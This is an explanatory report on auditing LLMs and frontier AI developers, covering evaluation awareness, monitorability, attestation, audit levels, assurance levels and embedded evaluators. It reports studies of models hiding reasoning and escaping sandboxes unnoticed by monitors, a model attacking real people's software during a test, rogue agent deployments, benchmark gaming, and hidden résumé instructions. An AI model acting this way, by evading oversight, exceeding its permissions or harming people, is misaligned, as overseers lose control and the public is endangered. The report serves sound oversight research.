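In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2's sister model, signs of evaluation awareness inside the model appeared to be linked to a specific choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no information on whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Repeating experiments like peralice's across many tasks would help answer that question.

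Auditors could rely less on tests if they could monitor models in real use. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports the AI Security Institute's finding that models are also becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports the main results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

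One experiment measured how hard a math problem models can solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could also realize, without leaving a trace, that it is being tested. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

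Another experiment tested whether models would break out of a simulated sandbox when told to, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards. It refused to try in 64 percent of rounds, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all rounds. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

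Bad behavior in a test can be serious even when the model believes that nothing is real, because that belief can be wrong. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

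### Proofs and attested hardware

If the company cooperates, cryptography can provide much stronger assurance than statistical tests about which model is running. To use zero-knowledge proofs, the company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each output, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. An employer could then confirm that every résumé score came from the version that the auditor tested.

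The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. They considered that such methods scaled too poorly for LLMs. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that cryptographic methods for fairness audits are intrusive, technically restrictive and not yet widely adopted.

Hardware attestation avoids most of the extra computation that a proof requires, because the model runs normally. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and weights loaded into it and signs the fingerprint with a key from the manufacturer. A customer can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the audited version. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025)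 evaluates this approach for detecting model substitution. The provider needs suitable hardware, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design.

Both methods could expose a provider that changes versions or treats the auditor differently, if ordinary customers also receive and check the proofs or attestations. They would be especially useful for the highest of the four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which is meant to withstand deception by the company. But they certify only what the commitment or fingerprint covers. If it covers only the weights, the vendor could still change the model's instructions or filter out some résumés before the model reads them.

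Neither method shows that a model is fair or safe, or that its training data were suitable. They also cannot detect evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves well only during tests has the same weights before, during and after the audit.

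## Why are LLM audits split into governance, model and application levels?

Even if an employer could confirm which LLM its résumé-ranking tool uses, it would still need to know what the audit of that LLM covered. The company that trained the LLM tested it without knowing about the tool, and the vendor built the tool without seeing how the LLM was trained. To address this, Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Luciano Floridi proposed three kinds of audit in *Auditing large language models*: a governance audit of the company that develops an LLM, a model audit of the LLM itself, and an application audit of a product built on it.

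### One model, many uses

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the developer's work is much further removed from any eventual harm with a general-purpose model than with a system built for one task, and that later uses can change the product itself. An auditor testing a new LLM cannot check whether it complies with employment law before anyone has decided to use it for hiring.

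Knowledge about an LLM is also split between its developers and its users. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how people will use them. Users know what they need from a system but may not know how it tends to fail.

The 2023 paper rejects auditing only the finished products because some sources of harm, such as the choice of training data, are under the LLM developer's control, and the developer should take precautions against the foreseeable ones. Auditing the LLM can also save work. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) notes that a flaw in one model update can spread to many products, and finding it once takes less effort than having every vendor look for it.

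The three levels combine older practices: IT auditors review how companies develop software, computer scientists test models, and certifiers check consumer goods before sale. The paper defends its design with seven claims:

1. Compliance audits alone are not enough, because LLMs have too many uses for any fixed set of rules to cover.
2. The auditors must come from outside, because a company under competitive pressure may ignore its own.
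3. The auditors and the company must work together, because the company has the expertise and controls access.
4. Audits must examine both the organization and the technology.
5. Technology audits need new methods, because the old ones assume a system with one well-defined function.
6. Model audits have a key role in finding an LLM's limits and telling the companies that build on it.
7. Some auditing must continue after release.

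The four researchers derived these claims by reviewing 126 documents and comparing the challenges that LLMs pose with what existing audit procedures can do. They then refined their scheme through more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers, but did not test it on a real company. The demands for outside auditors and for close collaboration are also hard to meet together, since auditors who help a company improve its model may later have to judge their own advice. The researchers concede that people can reasonably question how independent such auditors are.

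### What each audit examines

| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The company that develops the LLM | The LLM, after initial training and before adaptation | A product built on the LLM |
| Tasks | Review management, create an audit trail, map responsibilities | Measure capabilities and limits, review training data | Check the product's purpose and its effects |
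| Access | Staff, premises, documents and training data | The model and its training data | Usually queries and public information |
| Output | A full report on weaknesses | A report on properties and limits | Published results and logs of live use |
| Audience | Directors and managers, with extracts for regulators and product developers | The LLM's developer and product developers | The public, regulators and the LLM's developer |

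Governance auditors start by reviewing whether the company's procedures can catch risks specific to LLMs. They also create a dated record of the LLM's purpose, design choices, training data and tests, so that the company has to justify its decisions. Finally, they map who is responsible for what. The paper argues that governance audits could prevent some failures, citing the facial analysis programs that Buolamwini and Gebru tested. The companies improved their programs soon after the results came out, which suggests they could have found and fixed the problem earlier.

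The paper uses the term "white-box", from an earlier typology, for the access this work needs, although much of that access is organizational. In the same typology, model auditors have only "medium" access, even though they can change the model's parameters.

Model auditors have to choose properties to test without knowing the LLM's future uses. The paper recommends properties that relate to a known social or ethical risk, carry over predictably to products, and are measurable with existing tools. It gives four examples:

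- **Performance** is how well the LLM does on a range of tasks. The paper suggests collections of tests such as GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE, both of which leading models have long since outgrown.
- **Robustness** is how well the LLM handles unusual or hostile inputs. A test called AdvGLUE measures its resistance to deliberate attacks.
- **Information security** is how hard it is to extract training data, such as names and social security numbers, from the LLM.
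- **Truthfulness** is how well the LLM distinguishes fact from plausible fiction. TruthfulQA measures this with 817 questions from 38 fields.

A good TruthfulQA score does not show that an LLM will be truthful in a specialized field. The paper acknowledges the wider problem of construct validity, which is that a test may not measure the property it is named after. In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) extend the scheme to systems that produce images and other media. They name only performance, information security and robustness, and again stress that these are examples.

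Application audits have two parts. A functionality audit checks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical, and whether it fits the uses the LLM's developer intended. If the purpose is unlawful, it doesn't matter how well the LLM performs. An impact audit measures how the product affects users, social groups and the environment, whatever its purpose. It starts before release, for instance in a simulated setting, and continues afterward, sometimes with software that sends an alert when outputs cross a set limit.

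The paper would require governance and model audits of every LLM developer but application audits only of selected products. It also says application auditors usually need little access. But a hiring tool can keep people from getting jobs, so its auditor should at least be able to test each component separately.

### The résumé tool at each level

Each audit is meant to supply information to the others. To see how, suppose that the ranking tool goes through all three.

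The governance auditor finds that the LLM developer's terms allow hiring tools to use the model only if a person makes the final decision. Nobody at the company is responsible for handling vendors' reports of problems, so the auditor recommends appointing someone. The model auditor then finds that the LLM rates the same content lower when it contains small grammatical errors. The developer publishes this limitation in the model card, a short document describing what the model can and cannot do.

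The application auditor uses both findings. The employer planned to reject low-scoring applicants automatically, which would break the developer's terms, so in the functionality audit the auditor requires a recruiter to review those applicants. The auditor also checks whether the vendor dealt with the grammar problem. The vendor has added a step that corrects grammar before scoring, and tests show the difference in scores has almost disappeared.

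After launch, the impact audit finds that the tool selects 20 percent of applicants with domestic degrees but only 12 percent of equally experienced applicants with foreign ones, an impact ratio of 0.60. The vendor traces the gap to the LLM, which doesn't recognize many foreign qualifications, and sends the results to the developer, who updates the model card and plans to retrain the LLM. The next governance audit checks whether the report reached the right person and led to a change.

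This works only if the companies share what they learn. Governance reports usually stay confidential, so the vendor may see only an extract, and privacy law may limit what the vendor can tell the developer about applicants. Each level may also have a different auditor, since reviewing a company's management and testing a model take different skills. The paper leaves open who should do the audits, but it suggests that developers fund an independent industry body to carry out or commission all three.

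### An audit that follows one project

The three-level scheme examines the vendor's product but does not include a governance audit of the vendor. An internal audit could examine how the vendor made its decisions. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of whom worked at Google, describe an audit that a company's own staff carry out while a product is in development. It has five stages:

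| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Interview the staff and list who built each part | Map of the people involved, record of interviews |
| Artifact collection | Gather records and ask for missing ones | Checklist, model cards, descriptions of datasets |
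| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | Plan for repairs, design history, final report |

Throughout the audit, the team uses failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering. They list the ways a product could fail, then rank each failure by its likelihood and severity. They use the ranking to decide what to test, and update it with the results.

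Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with two imaginary products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. In the mapping stage, the auditors realize that this seemingly harmless product may fail more often for autistic people or people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The company could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and switch off the automatic trigger by default.

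The other product screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child in danger. In this example, the auditors might advise the company to cancel the project.

The early stages can take place before the system exists, so only part of this process is a post-hoc audit. The process would still produce evidence that an application audit might never uncover, such as documents showing who at the vendor chose the training data and who approved the release. Outside auditors could later use these documents.

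The main weakness of internal auditing is that the auditors share an employer with the people they audit. Raji and colleagues warn that the audit could become an exercise in protecting the company's reputation. The process also judges products mainly against the company's own principles, so a company with vague principles could pass easily. A vendor could use it to prepare for an outside audit, but it would be a poor substitute for one.

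### Can auditors reach all three levels?

The 2023 paper acknowledges that its scheme needs institutions that did not yet exist. It lists private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, nonprofits and international organizations as possible auditors, without choosing among them. Governance audits are practical only while few companies can train LLMs, and model audits would become harder to standardize if each user had a personal version of the model. Some harms, such as job losses from automation, call for political decisions, which audits cannot replace.

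*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) raises the more basic objection that auditors often cannot examine the governance or model level. Companies that rent an LLM as a service cannot demand to see the developer's records or the model's inner workings, and few laws require the developer to show them to anyone else.

Pinacho-Davidson also argues that evidence about ethics becomes more concrete as audits get closer to the user. On fairness, for example, a governance auditor can review the developer's methods for reducing bias, a model auditor can test hypothetical cases, and an application auditor can measure what happens to real groups of people. Pinacho-Davidson would therefore concentrate most of the auditing effort on applications.

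Under the proposal, the auditor first scans the LLM for dangerous behavior using only queries, and scores each problem by how much harm it could do and how easily it occurs. A harmful answer to an ordinary question counts as more severe than one that takes an elaborate attack to produce. The auditor then estimates the actual risk using knowledge of the product, its users and the organization's rules, which could change which problems take priority. Job applicants, for example, have a strong motive to hide instructions such as "rate this applicant highly" in their résumés, so an attack that is rare in general may be common in hiring.

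This is good advice for a vendor or employer with no power over the LLM's developer, but tests of the ranking tool cannot show whether the developer knew about a bias before release or what else it affects. Regulators can demand records that customers cannot, and the EU has added duties for developers of general-purpose models since the 2023 paper appeared. So the difficulty of access seems a better argument for stronger powers than for giving up on governance and model audits.

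### Companies that modify the model

Both versions of the blueprint leave out governance audits of the companies that build products, because there are so many of these companies that the audits would be hard to carry out. Schuett, who helped write the first version, later co-wrote *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), about the risks that these companies, and individuals, can create when they fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model. They might remove the model's refusal to help with chemical weapons, or accidentally weaken its safeguards while improving it for a legitimate purpose. In either case, an earlier model audit may no longer describe the model in use.

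A company that modifies a model may know too little about the original to spot new risks, and the original developer cannot foresee every change. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both, and rules requiring the original developer to limit risky modifications. They would regulate modifiers directly only if some could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. One duty they consider is testing the modified model for new dangerous abilities, which would in effect repeat part of the model audit.

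Industry guidelines already cover how companies that build products are run. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a set of security controls called the *AI Controls Matrix*, with separate audit guidelines for model providers, application providers, cloud companies and the platforms that connect models to business software. The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) include a check that a product gets an independent assessment at least every 12 months and after significant changes. They also cover the company's policies, staff responsibilities and repair plans. Much of this is a governance audit of the vendor, so the extra level that the 2023 paper declined to add looks more feasible now, though the guidelines don't show that thousands of small vendors can afford the audits.

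### Longer supply chains and AI agents

Three levels can also be too few to locate a failure. *AI Supply Chains* describes a hiring tool that uses the output of a chain of three other programs. One recognizes the characters in a document, another extracts the text, and a third predicts the candidate's quality. If the extraction program loses the right-hand column of a two-column résumé, the predictor may correctly give a low score to what is left. A model audit of the predictor would find nothing wrong. An application audit might detect the low score but not its cause, unless the auditor could inspect what each program passed to the next.

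AI agents, which plan and act over several steps with limited supervision, have a similar problem inside a single product. *AgentAudit* (2026) proposes recording everything an agent does during a task and scoring its planner, tools, memory and language model separately. A final answer can be correct even though one of these parts failed. For example, a hiring agent might pick a suitable candidate after reading confidential files it had no permission to open.

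In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) keep the three levels and add grades for the auditor's independence. The levels describe what an audit examines, but not who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and the system share components, or whether someone could have altered the evidence. Each of these three gets a grade from 0 to 3, and the lowest becomes the overall grade. Suppose the résumé vendor pays an outside firm, which gets a 2 for control. If the firm's auditing agent runs on the same LLM as the ranking tool, the audit gets a 0 for shared components and therefore a 0 overall.

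The reason for grading shared components is that two systems built on the same LLM tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses a certain kind of fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss the fault = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If p, the chance that each system misses the fault, is 20 percent, both will miss it 4 percent of the time when their misses are independent. That rises to 12 percent when the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and to 20 percent when it is 1, because the auditor then catches nothing that the other system misses.

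Using more auditors of the same kind helps only a little. A group of n auditors whose misses have correlation ρ is worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, nine auditors are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine LLM judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent ones, so even buying models from different companies may not help much. They also calculate that a typical internal audit of an agent would report only 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle see. That figure depends on assumed values, including a very high share of common failures, so it illustrates the problem but does not measure how well real audits work.

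The grades are most useful where an auditor relies on AI, and they don't replace any of the three levels. A person who repeats an important check shares no components with the software, though the same cases may still be difficult for both.

### Who is responsible when a failure falls between levels?

Suppose the LLM passes its model audit and the ranking tool passes its application audit in April. In August the developer updates the LLM. The new version passes the developer's general tests, but it gives lower scores to people with career breaks, and the tool starts to select fewer women. Both audit reports are accurate, but the application audit covered only the old version, so neither report covers the tool running on the new version, the combination that harmed applicants.

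Each company can see only part of what happened. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes earlier research on the "accountability horizon", meaning that a company cannot see past its own contractual partners. The employer has a contract with the vendor and may not know which LLM the tool uses.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls a layer of the system should answer for its failures. Under this rule, a contract naming the employer as the system's owner would not by itself make the employer responsible for the LLM. The rule is a reasonable starting point, but in the August case control was divided among three companies. The developer decided when to release the update and whether to announce it. The vendor may have been able to keep the old version until it had tested the new one. The employer decided how much weight to give the scores.

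If the vendor had notice and a choice of versions, it should bear much of the responsibility, because only it could test the new LLM in the tool before applicants encountered it. If the developer replaced the model without warning, more of the responsibility should move to the developer. Under a related rule in the EU's AI Act, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose legally becomes its provider, and the original provider must help it comply, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

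Proving each company's share is harder. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers harm involving four separate companies that supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy it, respectively. It proposes borrowing from American law on the cost of cleaning up polluted sites. Each contributor would be liable for its share and would need evidence to dispute it. This would help a rejected applicant, who has no access to any company's records. It could be unfair to a small vendor that can't obtain the records it needs for its defense from the LLM's developer.

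Sometimes the records don't exist. *No One to Blame* (2026) examines an open-source AI agent with a five-layer supply chain and no central way to shut it down. The agent could also edit one of its own files while running. The paper concludes that nobody could reconstruct the chain after an incident.

Companies can prepare for audits by keeping records that connect the levels. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a bank that fine-tunes another company's LLM to answer questions about mortgages. A committee at the bank approves both the LLM and the training data before fine-tuning begins. If the chatbot later gives bad advice, investigators need to know what the committee approved as well as what the chatbot wrote.

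*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes one way to protect such records. Each entry records who acted and includes a code calculated from the previous entry, so an entry that is changed later no longer matches the codes that follow. For the August update, the useful entries would be the developer's notice, the two version numbers, the vendor's test results and the name of whoever approved the switch. An application auditor could check in April that all three companies had agreed to keep these records.

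## How much confidence can an audit give?

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about a company from very different evidence. One may have queried a model for three weeks and accepted most of the company's claims about it, while the other spent years inspecting the company's computers and records. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can see how much an audit of a frontier developer relied on claims the auditor did not verify.

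The levels apply to companies whose general-purpose models are no more than about a year behind the best. They don't cover the résumé vendor, but the paper argues that an audit of such a vendor is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on.

### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Estimated cost | Feasible from (January 2026 estimate) |
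|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Several versions of one system through an API, reasoning traces, a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also output probabilities, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Also the weights of all models, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
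| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, and facilities at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper calls the costs very uncertain, and the last two dates depended on large investments beginning soon.

Suppose a developer claims that its best model cannot reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, and that it has trained nothing stronger. An AAL-1 auditor would run private tests of dangerous abilities, some with the safety filters off, and try to get around the safeguards. The auditor would also read the documents the developer supplies and interview a few key staff. The auditor might report that three weeks of testing through the API turned up no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of attack.

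Such an audit can catch abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of the safeguards, and obvious discrepancies between the company's policies and its documents. It can miss an ability that takes great skill to draw out. It also cannot detect a stronger model that the company has hidden, because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements.

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. The auditor also compares release checklists and decision records with what staff say happened. The auditor could then confirm the company's test results and that it followed its release procedure. These checks would expose careless work and cherry-picked results. But the auditor assumes that the sampled areas are typical, so a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud could still go unnoticed.

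AAL-3 auditors watch training runs and releases as they happen and can examine anything related to them. They could check the second half of the developer's claim by compute accounting, or tracking what the company's computers were used for. If the chips can do 100 units of work in a quarter and the auditors can account for 96, any secret training run used at most 4 units, which may be too little to produce a stronger model. The auditors could then report that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. They should detect most concealment, unless the company has corrupted the monitoring or several parties have colluded.

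AAL-4 auditors assume that the company is actively trying to deceive them. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, destroy some hardware to check it for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Hardware attestation helps establish what ran on the chips. The auditors could verify compliance with a cap on computing power even at a company that tries to evade it, but they could still miss a completely new evasion technique or chips compromised before delivery. One proposed use is verifying cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety.

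The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. By December 2026, only the target date for AAL-2 had passed. Assessments published that year suggest that auditors missed that date but came close to AAL-2 a few months later.

A higher level of audit requires fewer assumptions about the company's honesty, but even an auditor with complete access could reproduce a company's flawed test and repeat its mistake. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and they can't easily tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Companies also seldom make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly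 verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses this second problem by proposing that each assessment be built around stated safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify.

### Mistaking a part for the whole

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give readers a false picture of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes four kinds.

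Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. For example, a company's public chatbot may have strong safeguards while its engineers use an unreleased version that has permission to change the company's code. A favorable report on the chatbot would be accurate but would not cover the riskier version.

Configuration drift means the system in use no longer matches the one the auditor tested, even if the model's weights are the same. The company might relax a chatbot's filters or connect the chatbot to a new tool. An auditor who tested the chatbot before it could browse the web would know little about how it handles malicious instructions on a web page.

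Non-compositional safety is the paper's term for safe parts that form an unsafe whole. A model might refuse to write a complete piece of malware but help with each component when an agent program requests it separately. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low.

Boundary mismatch occurs when a company protects its public service well but its trade secrets badly. An auditor might find excellent user authentication and abuse monitoring on the API while the model's weights sit on a poorly defended server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of those protections. At least two frontier companies have lost AI research secrets to theft.

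Under the paper's proposal, auditors would avoid these errors by considering the whole company: its models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes safety decisions. Hardware records matter partly because they can reveal models unknown to outsiders. An auditor also needs to know who wrote a safety document and what incentives they had, or its errors will be hard to spot.

A model can be dangerous even while it is used only inside the company that developed it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the examples of a misaligned model running on the company's computers without permission or tampering with its successor's training. Apollo argues that testing a model's final version could not have caught problems like those that led OpenAI's autonomous systems to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because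 those problems arose much earlier in development.

### When findings expire

A sound conclusion about a whole company can become outdated within weeks, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends checking each part of the company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the API for changes in behavior.

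Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade after a material change. Similarly, an aviation organization must apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. Nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change for AI. If every small update counted, auditors could never finish, but a high threshold would let many small changes add up unnoticed.

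METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how quickly a finding can become outdated. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but it published that conclusion sixteen weeks later, on November 5. By then, Anthropic had issued a system card for a newer model, Mythos 5.1.

### Outside assessments in 2026

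*Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

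METR then assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR investigated whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

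The pilot's one-month window is typical of AAL-1, but its company-level scope is broader than is typical. The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also disclosed that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment about which redactions to contest. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

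Other reviews had less evidence to work from. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. The review does not meet AAL-1, which requires at least some testing of the system.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the assessment closest to AAL-2. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and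 AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

METR estimated from the main index that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

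The duration, interviews and internal records are close to what AAL-2 requires. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The work centered on the pace of research and was not a general audit of the company's safety practices. It also finished after the mid-2026 target.

This access let METR compare a public claim with private evidence that black-box tests could not have revealed. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR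 calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies to make a slowdown verifiable. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable.

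Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited about 30 AI companies, called the proposal "extremely naive". Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents may get no further than one with none, and needs above all to talk to people. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, which would make qualified auditors hard to find.

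But auditors who spend months among the staff may become reluctant to criticize them. Chiodo points out that they get a desk and a badge and go for drinks with the employees on Fridays. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) partly addresses this concern. It announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further by recommending a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits. These rules limit financial ties but cannot prevent friendships. Using several independent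 teams, as at the two highest assurance levels, would help more, because a team that had grown too close to the staff could not decide the verdict alone.

Chiodo and Edwards also objected to redaction. Chiodo said a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects commercial and political interests to decide what gets removed. Anthropic replies that some evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

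METR's November assessment is an early test of this arrangement. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. The redactions did not prevent METR from publishing the unwelcome finding about the early-warning threshold, but outsiders mostly have to trust its reading of evidence that METR itself considered open to several interpretations. Cotra's argument for making the evidence itself public therefore still applies.

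Embedding evaluators doesn't solve the problem of models that behave differently under observation, either. Chiodo wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when it detects no sign of being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of real interactions don't let auditors anticipate new problems.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyzes models' internals. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set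 its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire will publish some findings but will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares to contract work.

Critics told NPR that the program offers much less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over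 time.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the audit's conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it gives the company influence over the kind of evidence that Chiodo considers most important.

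Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it says its access is not "employee-like".

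Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive them in the unredacted report. The public report could therefore leave readers without a view of the company's full range of models, which company-wide audits are supposed to provide.

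## Can a legal requirement be turned into a benchmark score?

A compliance audit needs a fixed rule to test against, but laws on AI often state their rules too loosely to provide one, so even a thorough audit can leave open whether a model is lawful. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It doesn't specify how to measure robustness or how much of it a résumé-ranking tool needs.

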